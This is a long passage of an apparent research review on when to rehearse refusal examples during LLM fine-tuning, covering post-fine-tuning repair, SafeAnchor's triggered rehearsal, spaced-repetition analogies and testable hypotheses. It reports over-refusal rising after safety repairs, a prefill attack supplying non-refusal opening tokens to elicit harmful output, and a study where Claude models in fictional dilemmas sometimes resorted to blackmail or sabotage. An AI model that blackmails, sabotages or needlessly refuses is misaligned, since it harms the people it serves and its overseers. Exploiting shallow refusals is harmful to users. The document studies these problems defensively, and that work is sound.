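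| Model and task | Original model | After the task | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, queries | 1.5% | 18.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, summaries | 1.5% | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B, queries | 23.6% | 34.5% | 17.0% |
| Mistral-7B, summaries | 23.6% | 45.2% | 18.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, queries | 12.1% | 27.0% | 9.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, summaries | 12.1% | 33.9% | 10.3% |

Task scores fell by at most 0.3 points. The repair also worked on models trained on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, and reduced Llama's harmful compliance from 95.5% to zero.

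Zhang, He and colleagues explain this by proposing that refusals of different requests require similar weight changes. In Llama-3.1, the 20 strongest directions in the safety gradient accounted for 92% of its squared size, and the gradient from a single general refusal overlapped heavily with the average over many examples. The wording of the refusal still mattered. On a Llama-2 model trained on harmful data, a refusal specifically about malware left harmful compliance at 16.4%, while a general refusal reduced it to zero.

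One example cannot teach a model which of thousands of requests are harmful. The repaired models refused many other harmful requests and still did their ordinary tasks, so they must already have been able to tell harmful requests from ordinary ones to some extent. That fits the idea of displaced safety behavior. However, the models could have learned the distinction from pretraining data, which includes many discussions of harmful acts, rather than from safety training. Giving the same example to a model that never had safety training would help settle this.

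The experiment doesn't show that the end is the best time for rehearsal, because it didn't test the same ten presentations earlier in a run. It also used an example that an algorithm had selected from 256 candidates for its effect on safety and task performance.

Even so, the repair took only a minute or two of computing time, so it is practical to repeat. A company that fine-tunes models for customers could run a repair stage after every job, so that no task training comes between the last safety rehearsal and use. A developer who releases the weights publicly can't do this and has to rely on refusals that survive other people's training.

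### What a late block might cost

Fast recovery may be a sign of weak safety behavior. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) attributes both quick loss and quick recovery to shallow alignment, in which the wanted behavior depends on the first few tokens of the response. A few training steps can disrupt or restore those tokens. An end block might then teach a model to open with an apology again without making it less likely to continue a harmful answer.

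Bach and colleagues tested for this weakness by supplying the first four tokens of a response that was not a refusal. Under this attack, the original Llama-3.1 produced harmful content 47.4% of the time, the fine-tuned model 78.4% and the repaired model 63.0%. The repair reversed 93% of the increase in harmful responses to plain requests, but only about half of the increase under the attack. Testing with plain requests alone would have made the repaired model look almost as safe as the original. Rehearsal with short refusals could produce an even shallower repair, since the model would mostly learn how to begin a refusal.

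Shallow refusals matter more if someone trains the model again or users can control how a response begins. Bach and colleagues found that their repaired Qwen model tolerated random weight changes better than the fine-tuned one, but task training doesn't change weights at random. In Feng and colleagues' experiment with ordinary tasks, rehearsal only at the end of each task led to more than twice as much forgetting as the full widening schedule.

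A late block can also raise over-refusal. After the single-example repair, every rate in the table was lower than the original model's, which might reflect better judgment or a greater tendency to refuse any request. The main experiments measured ordinary task performance, which would not show whether the model had begun refusing harmless requests that sound harmful. When Zhao and colleagues used only harmful prompts for mid-training, harmful compliance fell to zero, but over-refusal rose sharply. A mixture with 25% harmful prompts gave the best balance.

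Putting the block at the end could make over-refusal worse, because no task training follows it. Task training tends to reduce over-refusal, as it did in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's Llama-3 model. The block therefore needs harmless requests that look harmful as well as harmful ones, preferably mixed so that it does not end with a long series of refusals.

Safety examples at the end can also interfere with the task the model has just learned, because they come after it in training. The lower helpfulness scores after harmlessness training are one example. Zhang, He and colleagues found that accuracy at writing database queries dropped noticeably as they added more safety examples to the repair, while safety improved little further. A low learning rate limits this damage but also weakens the repair. A developer who starts a new stage at a higher rate should begin with a few safety examples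 and measure task performance, harmful compliance and over-refusal before adding more.

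## Rehearsal triggered by measured forgetting

An end block trains the model on all of its safety examples even if the model still refuses everything it refused before fine-tuning. Under the triggered schedule in the running example, rehearsal starts only when a test shows a loss of safety, and it lasts ten steps. Flashcard software has followed a similar rule since the 1980s. Learners grade how well they remembered each item, and the grade determines when they see it again.

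### The SuperMemo-2 rule

Wozniak (1990), in *Application of a computer to improve the results obtained*, described the best-known rule of this kind, SuperMemo-2, which he had used to learn English vocabulary. After each review, the learner gives a grade q from 0 (a complete blank) to 5 (a perfect answer). The first gap is one day and the second is six. Each later gap is the previous one multiplied by the item's ease factor, EF, and rounded up. The ease factor starts at 2.5, never falls below 1.3, and changes after each review:

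EF ← EF + 0.1 − (5 − q) · (0.08 + 0.02 · (5 − q))

A grade of 4 leaves EF unchanged, because 0.1 − 1 × 0.10 = 0. An item that always gets a 4 therefore has gaps of 1, 6, 15 and 38 days, with reviews on days 1, 7, 22 and 60. If the learner gives it a 3 on day 22, EF drops to 2.36 and the next gap is 36 days. Any grade below 3 resets the gap to one day.

Wozniak arrived at the formula by trial and error. In his first year with it, he memorized 10,255 items in 41 minutes a day and retained 89.3% of them, but he had no matched comparison with fixed gaps. Later versions of the software replaced the formula, and according to SuperMemo's own history, the first version that fitted gaps to measured forgetting curves came in 1991. SuperMemo-2 also can't detect forgetting between reviews, so if the learner forgets the item on day 23, the lapse won't show up until the review on day 60.

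### Spaced Repetition Training

*When to Review* (Atreya, Batra and colleagues, 2026) applied the rule to language models that continue pretraining on new text. Its method, Spaced Repetition Training, gives each example its own ease factor and a gap counted in training steps. Perplexity replaces the learner's grade. It is e raised to the average loss per token, so a lower value means that the model predicts the text better. A perplexity below 50 is graded 5, and one of 5,000 or more is graded 0. Up to a fifth of each batch is old examples due for review, and the rest is new examples that are due.

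The comparison methods used the same 20/80 split. Uniform replay chose examples at random, and hardest-first replay chose those with the highest perplexity. The table shows how accurately TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, answered questions about old and new Wikipedia text.

| Training | Old knowledge | New knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.3% | 13.1% |
| New text only | 11.7% | 17.0% |
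| Uniform replay | 25.2% | 13.6% |
| Hardest-first replay | 27.4% | 38.8% |
| Spaced Repetition Training | 49.0% | about 20% |

The scheduled model kept far more old knowledge than the others, but forgetting alone doesn't explain a score of 11.7%, since each question had four possible answers and guessing would give 25%. Some of these models had probably lost the ability to answer in the expected form, and the schedule may have preserved that ability more than it preserved the facts. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the schedule's advantage over uniform replay was much smaller, 51.6% to 46.2%.

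Atreya and colleagues also tested the same Llama model on school arithmetic problems. It scored 77.6% before training, 38.8% after training on new text only, 76.7% with the schedule and 6.8% with uniform replay. If the last score is reliable, replaying old text at random is far more harmful than no replay, which conflicts with most other research on replay. Atreya and colleagues offer no firm explanation, and they trained only one model per condition, so a single failed run could account for the result.

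The share of old examples had an equally strange effect. TinyLlama's accuracy on old knowledge was 23.6% with a 5% share, 49.6% with 20% and 23.4% with 35%. It stayed below 28% at every higher share, including 95%. It is hard to see why raising the share from 20% to 35% would halve the model's accuracy. The main comparison used the 20% share, so its result may be due to chance if the peak is.

The published settings also give the schedule little influence over which examples are replayed. With batches of 512, one pass through the 31,729 new examples takes about 77 steps, which leaves about 7,900 slots for 31,729 old examples. At least three quarters of the old examples could never appear, let alone return after gaps of 1, 6 and 15 steps. Nearly all the old examples would be due throughout the run, and the program picks at random among those due, so its choices should have closely resembled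 uniform replay.

Two other differences make it harder to attribute the method's benefit to the timing of replay. The method schedules new examples as well as old ones, so some of the benefit may come from the order of the new examples. It also fills unused slots for old examples with new ones, and vice versa, so it may have replayed more or fewer old examples than uniform replay did.

Perplexity would be a poor grade for refusals. Suppose a stored refusal has 20 tokens, and a fine-tuned model gives the first token a probability of 1% and each of the others 80%. The model would start this refusal only once in a hundred responses. Yet the perplexity of the whole refusal is only about 1.6, which earns the top grade, so the program would postpone the example when it should rehearse it.

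### Rehearsing what the model has lost

Bai, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) had earlier looked for damaged examples directly. In *An Efficient Rehearsal Scheme for Catastrophic Forgetting Mitigation during Multi-stage Fine-tuning*, they called an old example collateral damage if the model got it right before fine-tuning and wrong afterwards. Finding such examples normally means running the model on old data, which takes computing time away from training. To avoid this extra computation, they sorted the old data into groups, such as languages, and counted failures among the examples the model was already rehearsing. Groups with more failures then got more rehearsal. If a model failed on 8 of 20 rehearsed requests about fraud and 1 of 20 about weapons, each fraud example would be eight times as likely to be rehearsed next.

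This balanced performance on old and new tasks better than random rehearsal did in text classification, question answering and translation. Methods that ran extra tests to choose their examples did no better than random rehearsal given the same amount of compute. A test that triggers safety rehearsal also has to improve results enough to justify the compute it uses.

Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, use measured forgetting to decide both how much old data to replay and which examples to choose. At each step, the training program scores twice as many examples as the batch can hold and keeps the top-scoring half. An old example's score is the rise in its loss since training began. A new example's score is its current loss minus its loss under a model that has already specialized in the new material. Old examples all score zero at the start, so there is almost no replay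 at first. Replay's share rises to between 19% and 32% by the end.

Thede and colleagues also ran a comparison that was close to matched-dose. They fixed the replay share at their method's average and chose both old and new examples by the same scores. With the share fixed, picking the most forgotten old examples was barely better than picking at random. Forgetting fell substantially only when old and new examples were selected from a single pool, which let the amount of replay change during the run. This is fairly good evidence that the timing of replay matters for general text, though the experiments did not cover refusals.

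Forgetting measured in one model may be enough to schedule rehearsal for another. Thede and colleagues recorded the batches chosen while training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, then used the same sequence to train a 9-billion-parameter one. The larger model forgot slightly less than when its own losses determined the batches. If forgetting is that predictable, a developer could measure it once on a small model and reuse the timing as a fixed schedule.

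The method worked less well on tests of the Qwen models' abilities because their pretraining data was unavailable, so the replay used another company's data. A model can lower its loss on substitute text by learning that text, without recovering what it forgot. Developers who rehearse with safety examples written for a different model have the same problem.

### SafeAnchor

In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested triggered rehearsal on safety behavior. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, then law, then code, with 5,000 examples and three epochs per domain. After each domain, they tested the model on 200 harmful requests and used a classifier to count the refusals. If the count fell below 95% of its original value, they trained the model for 200 more steps on a mixture of safety examples and the latest domain data.

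SafeAnchor also protects refusals throughout training. It removes most of each task update's component along directions important for safety, much like the gradient correction that Alssum and colleagues tested. It also penalizes changes in the model's responses to safety prompts. The table shows the effect of adding each part of SafeAnchor. The safety score averages measures of refusal, truthfulness and freedom from bias.

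| Training | Safety score | Domain performance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4 | 38.2 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| LoRA with 10% safety examples mixed in | 64.8 | 60.9 |
| Gradient correction | 82.4 | 60.8 |
| Gradient correction and penalty | 83.7 | 61.1 |
| Full method, with triggered rehearsal | 85.2 | 61.4 |

Triggered rehearsal added 1.5 points, compared with nearly 39 for the gradient correction. Over five runs of three domains each, the test triggered rehearsal only 3 times out of 15, once after law and twice after code. The average reading in these cases rose from 86.2 before rehearsal to 88.9 afterwards. In the two runs that needed rehearsal after code, 100 steps brought the reading to 88.0 and 200 steps to 88.9, while 800 steps brought it only to 89.2 and lowered domain performance by 1.4 points.

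Even the 1.5-point gain is uncertain. When Guo, Wu and Yiu loosened the threshold from 95% to 85% of the original value, the final safety score was 82.7, a point lower than with no triggered rehearsal. Occasional rehearsal is unlikely to make a model less safe than no rehearsal, so differences of about a point are probably random variation.

It is also unclear which measurement triggered the repairs. The method calls for a refusal rate, but the stated threshold of 86.83 is 95% of the original safety score of 91.4. The one reading that triggered a repair after law training was 86.4, and no whole number of refusals out of 200 gives 86.4%. Guo, Wu and Yiu did not compare triggered rehearsal with the same number of repair steps at fixed times, so we can't tell from their results whether the triggered repairs came at good times.

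### False alarms and missed losses

A refusal rate measured on a limited number of prompts is only an estimate. For a true rate p and n prompts, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

With a true refusal rate of 90% and 200 prompts, the standard error is √(0.09 / 200) = 0.021, or about 2 points. A threshold 2 points below the true rate will therefore often trigger rehearsal by chance. The table compares this threshold with SafeAnchor's 5% tolerance, assuming each test uses 200 new prompts and the developer knows the original rate exactly. The running example has ten tests, one after every 50 task steps.

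| Rehearse if the measured rate is | False alarm in one test | At least one false alarm in ten tests | Detects a fall to 85% | Detects a fall to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 88% | 14% | 79% | 86% | over 99% |
| Below 85.5% | 2% | 15% | 53% | 97% |

The tight threshold would nearly always waste some safety examples, and the loose one would miss almost half of the moderate losses. The developer can improve on both by repeating the test with 200 new prompts whenever the rate is below 88%, and rehearsing only if it is below 88% again. False alarms then drop to about 2% per test, and the rule still detects a fall to 85% about three times in four.

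SafeAnchor's readings before repair averaged 0.6 points below its threshold. If they were refusal rates on 200 requests, the standard error was about 2.4 points, so chance may have triggered some of the three repairs. In that case, the measured recovery would overstate the repairs' effect, because a model whose reading was low by chance will tend to score higher on the next test even without a repair.

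Reusing the same prompts removes the error from choosing different ones, but the responses still vary. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four models on 876 harmful requests under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, which controls how random the responses are. Depending on the model, the verdict (refusal, partial answer or compliance) varied across these combinations for 18% to 28% of the requests. Even at a temperature of zero, 5% to 12% of the verdicts changed between seeds. For one Llama model, a single response matched the majority verdict 92.5% of the time. Copyright requests were by far the least stable, so a developer could reduce the noise by leaving them out of the test.

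The judge adds its own errors. In Larsen's experiments, two judge models agreed on 89.1% of the responses they both labeled. A loss-based trigger doesn't need a judge, but Lu and colleagues, who developed the MSSR replay method, warn that brief fluctuations in the loss can trigger rehearsal.

Safety measurements also tend to become less consistent after fine-tuning, which is when a trigger depends on them. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested the same models repeatedly and generally found more variation in the results of the fine-tuned ones. Results also vary between training runs. After four epochs on the same data, a small Llama model complied with 73% of 440 harmful requests with one random seed and 82% with another. Comparing a triggered schedule with a fixed one therefore requires several training runs of each.

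### Delay and the cost of testing

A triggered schedule starts rehearsal only after the model has already forgotten something. Guo, Wu and Yiu tested their model once per domain, so a loss could go unrepaired for more than 900 steps. More frequent tests shorten the delay, but a small loss may still go undetected for several tests in a row. If the model is frozen after the run, the delay probably does little harm as long as the run ends with a test and any necessary repair, since short repair stages can restore most refusals of plain requests.

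If safety holds up early and collapses late, as it did in Wang and colleagues' Qwen model, most of the triggered rehearsal will come when the learning rate is low and each step has the least effect. The developer could raise the learning rate for rehearsal steps, but to keep the comparison fair, would also have to raise it for rehearsal in the other schedules.

Testing also takes time because the model has to write a response to every prompt. SafeAnchor's test took 4.8 minutes after each domain, compared with about two hours of training. At the same speeds, training on the running example's 5,500 examples would take about 47 minutes, and ten tests would take 48 minutes. Measuring the loss on stored refusals is much faster, but it is a less direct sign of harmful compliance.

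### Losses that a refusal test misses

A test that uses only harmful requests can't detect over-refusal, and the repairs it triggers can make over-refusal worse. Every repair, even one triggered by a false alarm, makes the model more likely to refuse, and no test result triggers training to refuse less. Guo, Wu and Yiu did not measure over-refusal, so part of SafeAnchor's small gain may have come from a greater tendency to refuse any request.

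A second test on harmless requests that look harmful would reveal this, but it would also raise more false alarms. The choice of harmless examples for the repairs also matters. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) reports that 248 harmless examples built around wording from the harmful training requests limited over-refusal better than about 22,000 general Alpaca examples.

The test prompts should also come from a different dataset than the rehearsal examples. If both come from the same one, a few steps of rehearsal can raise the test score by teaching the model that dataset's style, and the trigger will stop firing before the model reliably refuses other harmful requests. Spaced Repetition Training and the method of Bai and colleagues are extreme cases, because they measure forgetting on the rehearsed examples themselves. SafeAnchor largely avoids this problem by taking its safety examples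 from BeaverTails and its test requests from HarmBench. But its final evaluation also uses 200 HarmBench requests. If a developer repairs a model until it passes a test, a good score on that test is no longer independent evidence of safety, so the final evaluation needs requests that were not used to trigger repairs.

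## Where the analogy to human memory breaks down

Researchers who borrow rehearsal schedules from memory research usually say little about why the borrowing should work. Feng and colleagues justify widening gaps by pointing out that forgetting is typically fast at first and slower later, and Lu and colleagues cite Ebbinghaus's curve for the same purpose. Written out for safety examples, the argument is:

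1. People forget in a regular way, quickly at first and then more slowly.
2. Spaced practice counters this forgetting through known mechanisms.
3. Neural networks forget in the same way.
4. The mechanisms behind the spacing effect have counterparts in fine-tuning.
5. Therefore, a given dose of safety examples should protect refusals better if developers space it out than if they mass it.

The claim about human forgetting is broadly right, but the claim about mechanisms is weaker, because psychologists agree that spacing works and disagree about why. *Spacing Repetitions Over Long Timescales* notes that researchers generally rejected earlier explanations based on consolidation, the gradual stabilization of a new memory. It instead proposes reconsolidation, in which retrieving a memory makes it temporarily unstable, so that new experience can build on it. Since nobody knows which process matters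 most in people, the comparison with networks has to cover several candidate processes.

### The shape of forgetting

Kline (2025), in *Human-like Forgetting Curves in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for a human-like forgetting curve in a small network that recognized handwritten digits. He removed every 8 from the training data and continued training for 80 epochs. His recall score, which compares the network's internal representation of an 8 with stored representations of all ten digits, fell quickly from 0.29 to about 0.20 and then leveled off near 0.18. A power law, one of the formulas psychologists use for human forgetting, fit the decline closely. But the score does not measure the share of 8s that the network recognized. Even the fully trained network scored only 0.29, and an image that resembled all ten digits equally would score 0.10.

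Different processes can produce the same forgetting curve. Suppose an old behavior depends equally on two weights that both start at 1, and a new task pulls both toward zero. If each step halves the first weight and takes 5% off the second, their average drops by 27.5% on the first step but by only about 5% on the eleventh. Each weight still shrinks by the same percentage at every step, and the average's decline slows only because the first weight is already close to zero. Psychologists have a similar problem. According to *Human-inspired Perspectives* (2024), a survey of memory in AI, averaging several exponential curves can produce a power curve that describes none of them. We therefore can't tell from a fast-then-slow decline whether people and networks forget for the same reason.

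Averages can also hide what happens to single examples. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, fine-tuned two image classifiers on retinal scans and bird photographs, and tested them on every training image after every epoch. Only 0.1% to 0.8% of the images showed the steady decline that a forgetting curve describes. The others stayed correctly classified, were never classified correctly, or switched back and forth. For images that a classifier forgot at least once, an exponential curve fit no better than a flat line. This casts some doubt on Lu and colleagues' replay method, which assumes that a model's memory of each example decays exponentially. But the classifiers had no second task to learn, and every image stayed in the training data, so the results may not apply to forgetting caused by a new task.

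Daga and Ramu also used the fitted forgetting rates to decide how often to show each image, with the total number of presentations fixed. They found no reliable advantage over uniform sampling in any of 48 comparisons, although with three runs per condition they could have detected only differences of about four points or more. The rates were fairly stable from run to run, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.59, so noise in them doesn't fully explain the result.

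Kline found something that looked like a spacing effect. Whenever the recall score fell below 80% of its original value, the program added extra 8s until the score recovered. The gaps between these reviews grew from about 4 epochs to 10 and then 31. But the reviews varied in length, and he did not compare them with the same number of 8s in a single block. The reviews also raised the score, to more than 0.45 by the fifth. Falling from 0.45 to the threshold of about 0.23 is nearly four times as large a drop as falling there from 0.29, so the gaps could have widened even if the network forgot as fast as before.

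*Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019) reports a similar pattern, in which a network forgot its first task more slowly after relearning it several times. More sessions also meant more total practice, so the slower forgetting might come from the extra practice alone.

Neural networks may have no typical forgetting curve. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) found that the amount and course of forgetting varied across settings, and that gradient descent causes some forgetting even when the data never changes. The loss of refusals also varies, with some models losing most of their safety early in fine-tuning and others late. The premise that networks forget as people do is therefore too general to support any particular rehearsal schedule.

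### What happens between rehearsals

In living cells, some processes continue after a study session ends. Smolen and colleagues describe how spaced stimulation of sea slug neurons raised levels of the gene-activating protein CREB1 for at least 24 hours. An opposing protein dropped about 12 hours after the stimulation, so another stimulus at that point might work especially well. Cells outside the nervous system may also respond better to spaced stimulation, according to *Engineering Basal Cognition*. Spacing effects may therefore not require a brain, but these biological explanations require a process that runs between stimuli.

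A model has no such process. The gap between two rehearsals contains only task training, which causes the damage. The best counterpart to elapsed time is model time or a count of steps. Human forgetting sometimes depends on a similar count. In *Forgetting dynamics for items of different categories*, recognition depended on how many items people had seen since the one in question, not on how much time had passed. This supports the comparison between human interference and forgetting in networks, but it doesn't explain how a gap could make the next rehearsal more effective.

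Sleep is the best-known process that occurs in the gap between study sessions. *Sleep prevents catastrophic forgetting in spiking neural networks* explains that researchers originally saw interleaved training as an approximation of sleep, when the brain may reactivate old memories in mixed order. On that view, shuffling safety examples into the task data is the counterpart of sleep, so spacing out rehearsal would correspond to spacing out periods of sleep rather than study sessions.

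Ordinary fine-tuning has no sleep phase, though some researchers have added one to training. In *Sleep-like unsupervised replay reduces catastrophic forgetting in artificial neural networks*, Tadros, Krishnan and colleagues (2022) fed a network noise and changed its connections using a local rule that needed no correct answers. The network recovered tasks it had forgotten. In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) activate new parameters during the sleep phase, transfer knowledge into them from faster-changing parts of the model, and then train the model on data it has generated.

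The missing sleep phase may not matter much, however. In the small networks of *Replay in the Silent Degrees of Freedom* (2026), replay between ordinary training steps worked at least as well as a separate offline phase. The offline version was about ten points worse while new data was arriving, because it repaired old tasks only during that phase. Sleep may not explain the human spacing effect either. *Very Similar Spacing-Effect Patterns in Very Different Learning/Practice Domains* found that a gap of about 12 hours worked best for both vocabulary and visual acuity practice, and concluded that sleep could not account for it. In *Sleep after learning aids the consolidation of factual knowledge, but not relearning*, people who slept between two sessions remembered more at the start of the second, but sleep did not improve their relearning.

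### What happens at a rehearsal

Study-phase retrieval theory depends on an act of recall, which ordinary fine-tuning lacks because the training program supplies the desired response along with the request. The nearest counterpart is the model's prediction of that response, and the size of the weight update depends on how wrong the prediction is. A confident, correct prediction therefore leaves the weights almost unchanged, whereas people benefit from recalling something successfully.

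Training with rewards is somewhat closer to human retrieval practice. In part of Behrouz and colleagues' method, the model continues a partly hidden text, and its reward depends on how close it comes to the original. A developer could likewise give a model harmful requests and reward its refusals. But many reward methods learn by comparing several responses to the same request. If the model refuses every time, all the responses earn about the same reward, which leaves little to reinforce.

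Unlike a person, a network doesn't tire of repeats, and it processes the hundredth copy of an example in the same way as the first. Its counterpart to inattention is the shrinking gradient. For a model with output f(x), a target y and a loss of half the squared error, the gradient on one example is

∇L = (f(x) − y) · ∇f(x)

The gradient is the product of the error and how strongly the output responds to each weight. If training moves the output from 0.2 to 0.95 when the target is 1, the error shrinks from 0.8 to 0.05. The gradient becomes a sixteenth as large if the output's sensitivity to the weights stays the same. An immediate repeat is therefore mostly wasted, as it may be in people, but in the model this is only because there is little error left to correct.

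A small example shows how spacing can help a network for this reason. Suppose a model has two weights. It gets the safety example right when w₁ = 1, and the task example right when w₁ + w₂ = 0. It starts at (1, 0), and each stretch of training changes the weights just enough to get its own example right. Task training moves the weights to (0.5, −0.5), and one rehearsal moves them to (1, −0.5). Two more rehearsals right after that change nothing. If each of the three rehearsals instead follows a stretch of task training, the weights end at (1, −0.875), which is closer to (1, −1), where the model gets both examples right.

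| Schedule | w₁ after the last rehearsal | After more training on the same task | After a different task, which needs w₁ = w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rehearsals in a row | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Three spaced rehearsals | 1 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

Both schedules look equally good at first, but spaced rehearsal protects the safety example much better when training on the same task resumes, because alternating between the two examples has moved the weights closer to (1, −1), which suits both. When training switches to the different task, spaced rehearsal does worse. A language model has billions of weights and much more room for solutions that suit several tasks, so changing tasks may do far less harm. Still, this two-weight example produces something like the human spacing effect without any consolidation, retrieval or inattention.

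### Synapses with several timescales

Benna and Fusi (2015), in *Computational principles of biological memory*, built a model of a synapse, the connection between two neurons, in which the gap between events matters. They compare it to a row of beakers joined by tubes. The liquid level in the first beaker is the strength of the connection, which corresponds to a weight in a network. Each later beaker is larger and has a narrower tube, so its level changes more slowly. For a beaker in the middle of the row, with size C(k) and level u(k),

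C(k) · du(k)/dt = g(k−1) · (u(k−1) − u(k)) + g(k) · (u(k+1) − u(k))

where g(k) is the width of the tube between beaker k and the next one. Liquid can flow in both directions, so the slower beakers can restore the first. If two beakers of sizes 1 and 3 both stand at level 1, removing one unit of liquid empties the first. Liquid then flows back until both stand at 0.75. An ordinary weight that a task step lowers from 1 to 0 stays at 0 until another step changes it.

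In one simulation, Benna and Fusi strengthened the synapse three times and measured it 100 time steps after the last event. Gaps of about 40 steps between events worked best. With longer gaps, the liquid had nearly settled before the next event, so little accumulated. With shorter gaps, a beaker could reach its upper limit and spill.

This result depends on the limit. Without it, the effects of separate events would add up, and each would fade roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of its age. Three events with no gap would leave a strength of 3/√100 = 0.30 at the test. With 40-step gaps, they would leave 1/√100 + 1/√140 + 1/√180 = 0.26, so massing would be better. Ordinary fine-tuning has something like the limit, because gradients shrink on examples the model already gets right. But its weights have no slower variables to store the change and later restore it. The AdamW optimizer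 keeps running averages of recent gradients, not of the weights' earlier values.

Researchers can add the missing variables. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Complex Synapses*, Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath (2018) trained simple agents to find a reward that kept moving between opposite corners of a grid. After the first switch, agents with Benna and Fusi's synapses relearned each location much faster than an ordinary agent. The neural network version used 30 variables for every weight, so an 8-billion-parameter language model would need 240 billion variables.

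Penalties on weight changes approximate the beaker model with less computation. *Policy Consolidation for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows that the beaker model pulls weights toward their earlier values over several timescales. The penalties in Feng and colleagues' replay method and in Lisa, which alternates safety and user data, pull weights toward a single earlier point.

### Recency and lag mistaken for spacing

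Some artificial systems show a "spacing effect" that has little to do with the human one. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) stored facts as embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text) and retrieved them by similarity. They stored three copies of each of 100 facts, added noise that grew with a copy's age, and mixed in 25,000 other sentences. After 30 simulated days, the system retained 99.4% of the facts whose copies were spread over two weeks, but only 23.0% of those whose copies were stored within two minutes.

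At the test, the latest copy was 14 days old in the spaced condition and 30 days old in the massed condition. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that the result may show only that the latest trace dominates when older traces are noisier. Human experiments avoid this problem by keeping the retention interval equal across groups. A comparison of safety schedules needs the same control, or a benefit of recent rehearsal could be mistaken for a benefit of spacing.

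The evidence on interference is stronger. With the same built-in decay over time, the forgetting curve was almost flat when no other memories competed and close to the human curve with 10,000 competitors. However, the close match required a search for suitable settings. The experiment also concerns competition between stored items, not changes to a network's weights.

*Right Time to Learn* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses "spacing" to mean a lag between two networks. A teacher network trains for a set number of steps, then stays fixed while a student network trains on the same batches and partly imitates it. The lag raised the student's image classification accuracy by up to 2.3 points. But the student never returns to old material after a gap, and Sun and colleagues measured its accuracy on new images, not how much it forgot. They attribute the gain to a flatter minimum of the loss.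 Flatter minima might protect refusals, since Ung and colleagues found more forgetting with sharper ones, but a developer could look for a flatter minimum without changing when rehearsal happens.

### Refusal as an item or a disposition

The analogy also assumes that refusing harmful requests is like remembering something. The spacing effect concerns repeated study of the same material, but in the running example, each of the 500 safety examples appears only once. Spreading them out is therefore spaced rehearsal only if refusal is a general tendency that every safety example strengthens.

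Training can improve a model's behavior in familiar situations without changing its wider disposition. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which Anthropic's Claude models sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar cases in which the AI behaved well reduced its rate of bad behavior from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and more data of this kind lowered it to about 1%. Yet training directly on such cases did not reduce bad behavior in separate automated audits.

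A different dataset contained conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave careful advice. Three million tokens of this data matched the effect of 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and the resulting model did better in the audits. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude improved the advice by rewriting it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate of bad behavior rose from about 1% to 19%.

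Kutasov and colleagues' experiments did not vary the timing of training, and they tested Claude's own conduct in dilemmas, not refusals after fine-tuning. They do show a risk for safety rehearsal. If the rehearsed examples strengthen only the model's responses to similar requests, a better schedule may preserve those responses while refusals of other harmful requests still weaken. Some of the improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that stage also trained the model to be harmless, so it doesn't show whether they would survive training on an unrelated task.

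Spacing could still help even if refusal is a disposition. Smolen and colleagues cite a study in which spacing helped children generalize concepts. In rats that had learned to fear a signal, spaced extinction trials worked better than massed ones. The rats had to learn not to respond as they had before, which resembles refusing a request more than recalling a word does.

### What survives of the analogy

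Interference still applies to fine-tuning, because new training changes weights that old behavior depends on. Part of the case against massed practice also applies, since a model learns little from an immediate repeat. Both follow from the gradient step, so neither depends on the analogy to human memory.

The rest of the analogy is mainly a source of ideas. In ordinary fine-tuning, there is no reason to expect that the best gap between rehearsals will lengthen with the retention interval, as it does in people, or that each gap should be wider than the last. Sleep and retrieval have counterparts only in methods that change the training procedure or the model itself. The human evidence therefore can't establish that spaced safety rehearsal will help. Spacing may still protect refusals by moving the weights toward values that suit both safety and the task, but that benefit could shrink or reverse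 when a customer trains the model on something new.

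## Testable hypotheses about scheduling safety examples

No published experiment appears to have compared schedules for safety examples within a fine-tuning run while holding the dose fixed, so the seven hypotheses below are conjectures. They are based on human memory research, replay experiments with ordinary tasks and a few studies of safety training. The predictions apply to the running example. A difference in harmful compliance counts if it is at least 3 percentage points and unlikely to be due to chance.

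| | Hypothesis | Prediction | Result that would refute it | Section with the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At equal dose and equal learning rate, timing makes no difference | The shuffled, first, even, widening and last schedules all end within 3 points of one another | Any two of them differ by more | Where the analogy to human memory breaks down |
| 2 | Spread rehearsal beats one early block | Even blocks end with lower harmful compliance than the "first" schedule | The "first" schedule does as well or better | The spacing effect in human memory |
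| 3 | Widening gaps beat equal gaps only when early updates are larger | Widening blocks win if task updates shrink during the run, and tie with even blocks if they don't | Widening blocks win in both cases or in neither | Spaced replay schedules in neural networks |
| 4 | A final block wins if the model is then frozen | The "last" schedule has the lowest harmful compliance at the end of the run | Another schedule with the same dose does as well or better | Safety examples at the end of a run |
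| 5 | Spread rehearsal wins if more training follows | After a second harmless fine-tune, even blocks have lower harmful compliance than the "last" schedule | The "last" schedule is still as good or better | Safety examples at the end of a run |
| 6 | Placing harmful requests beside harmless look-alikes lowers over-refusal | Putting each pair in one batch lowers over-refusal and leaves harmful compliance unchanged | Over-refusal stays the same, or falls only as harmful compliance rises | Interleaved and blocked practice |
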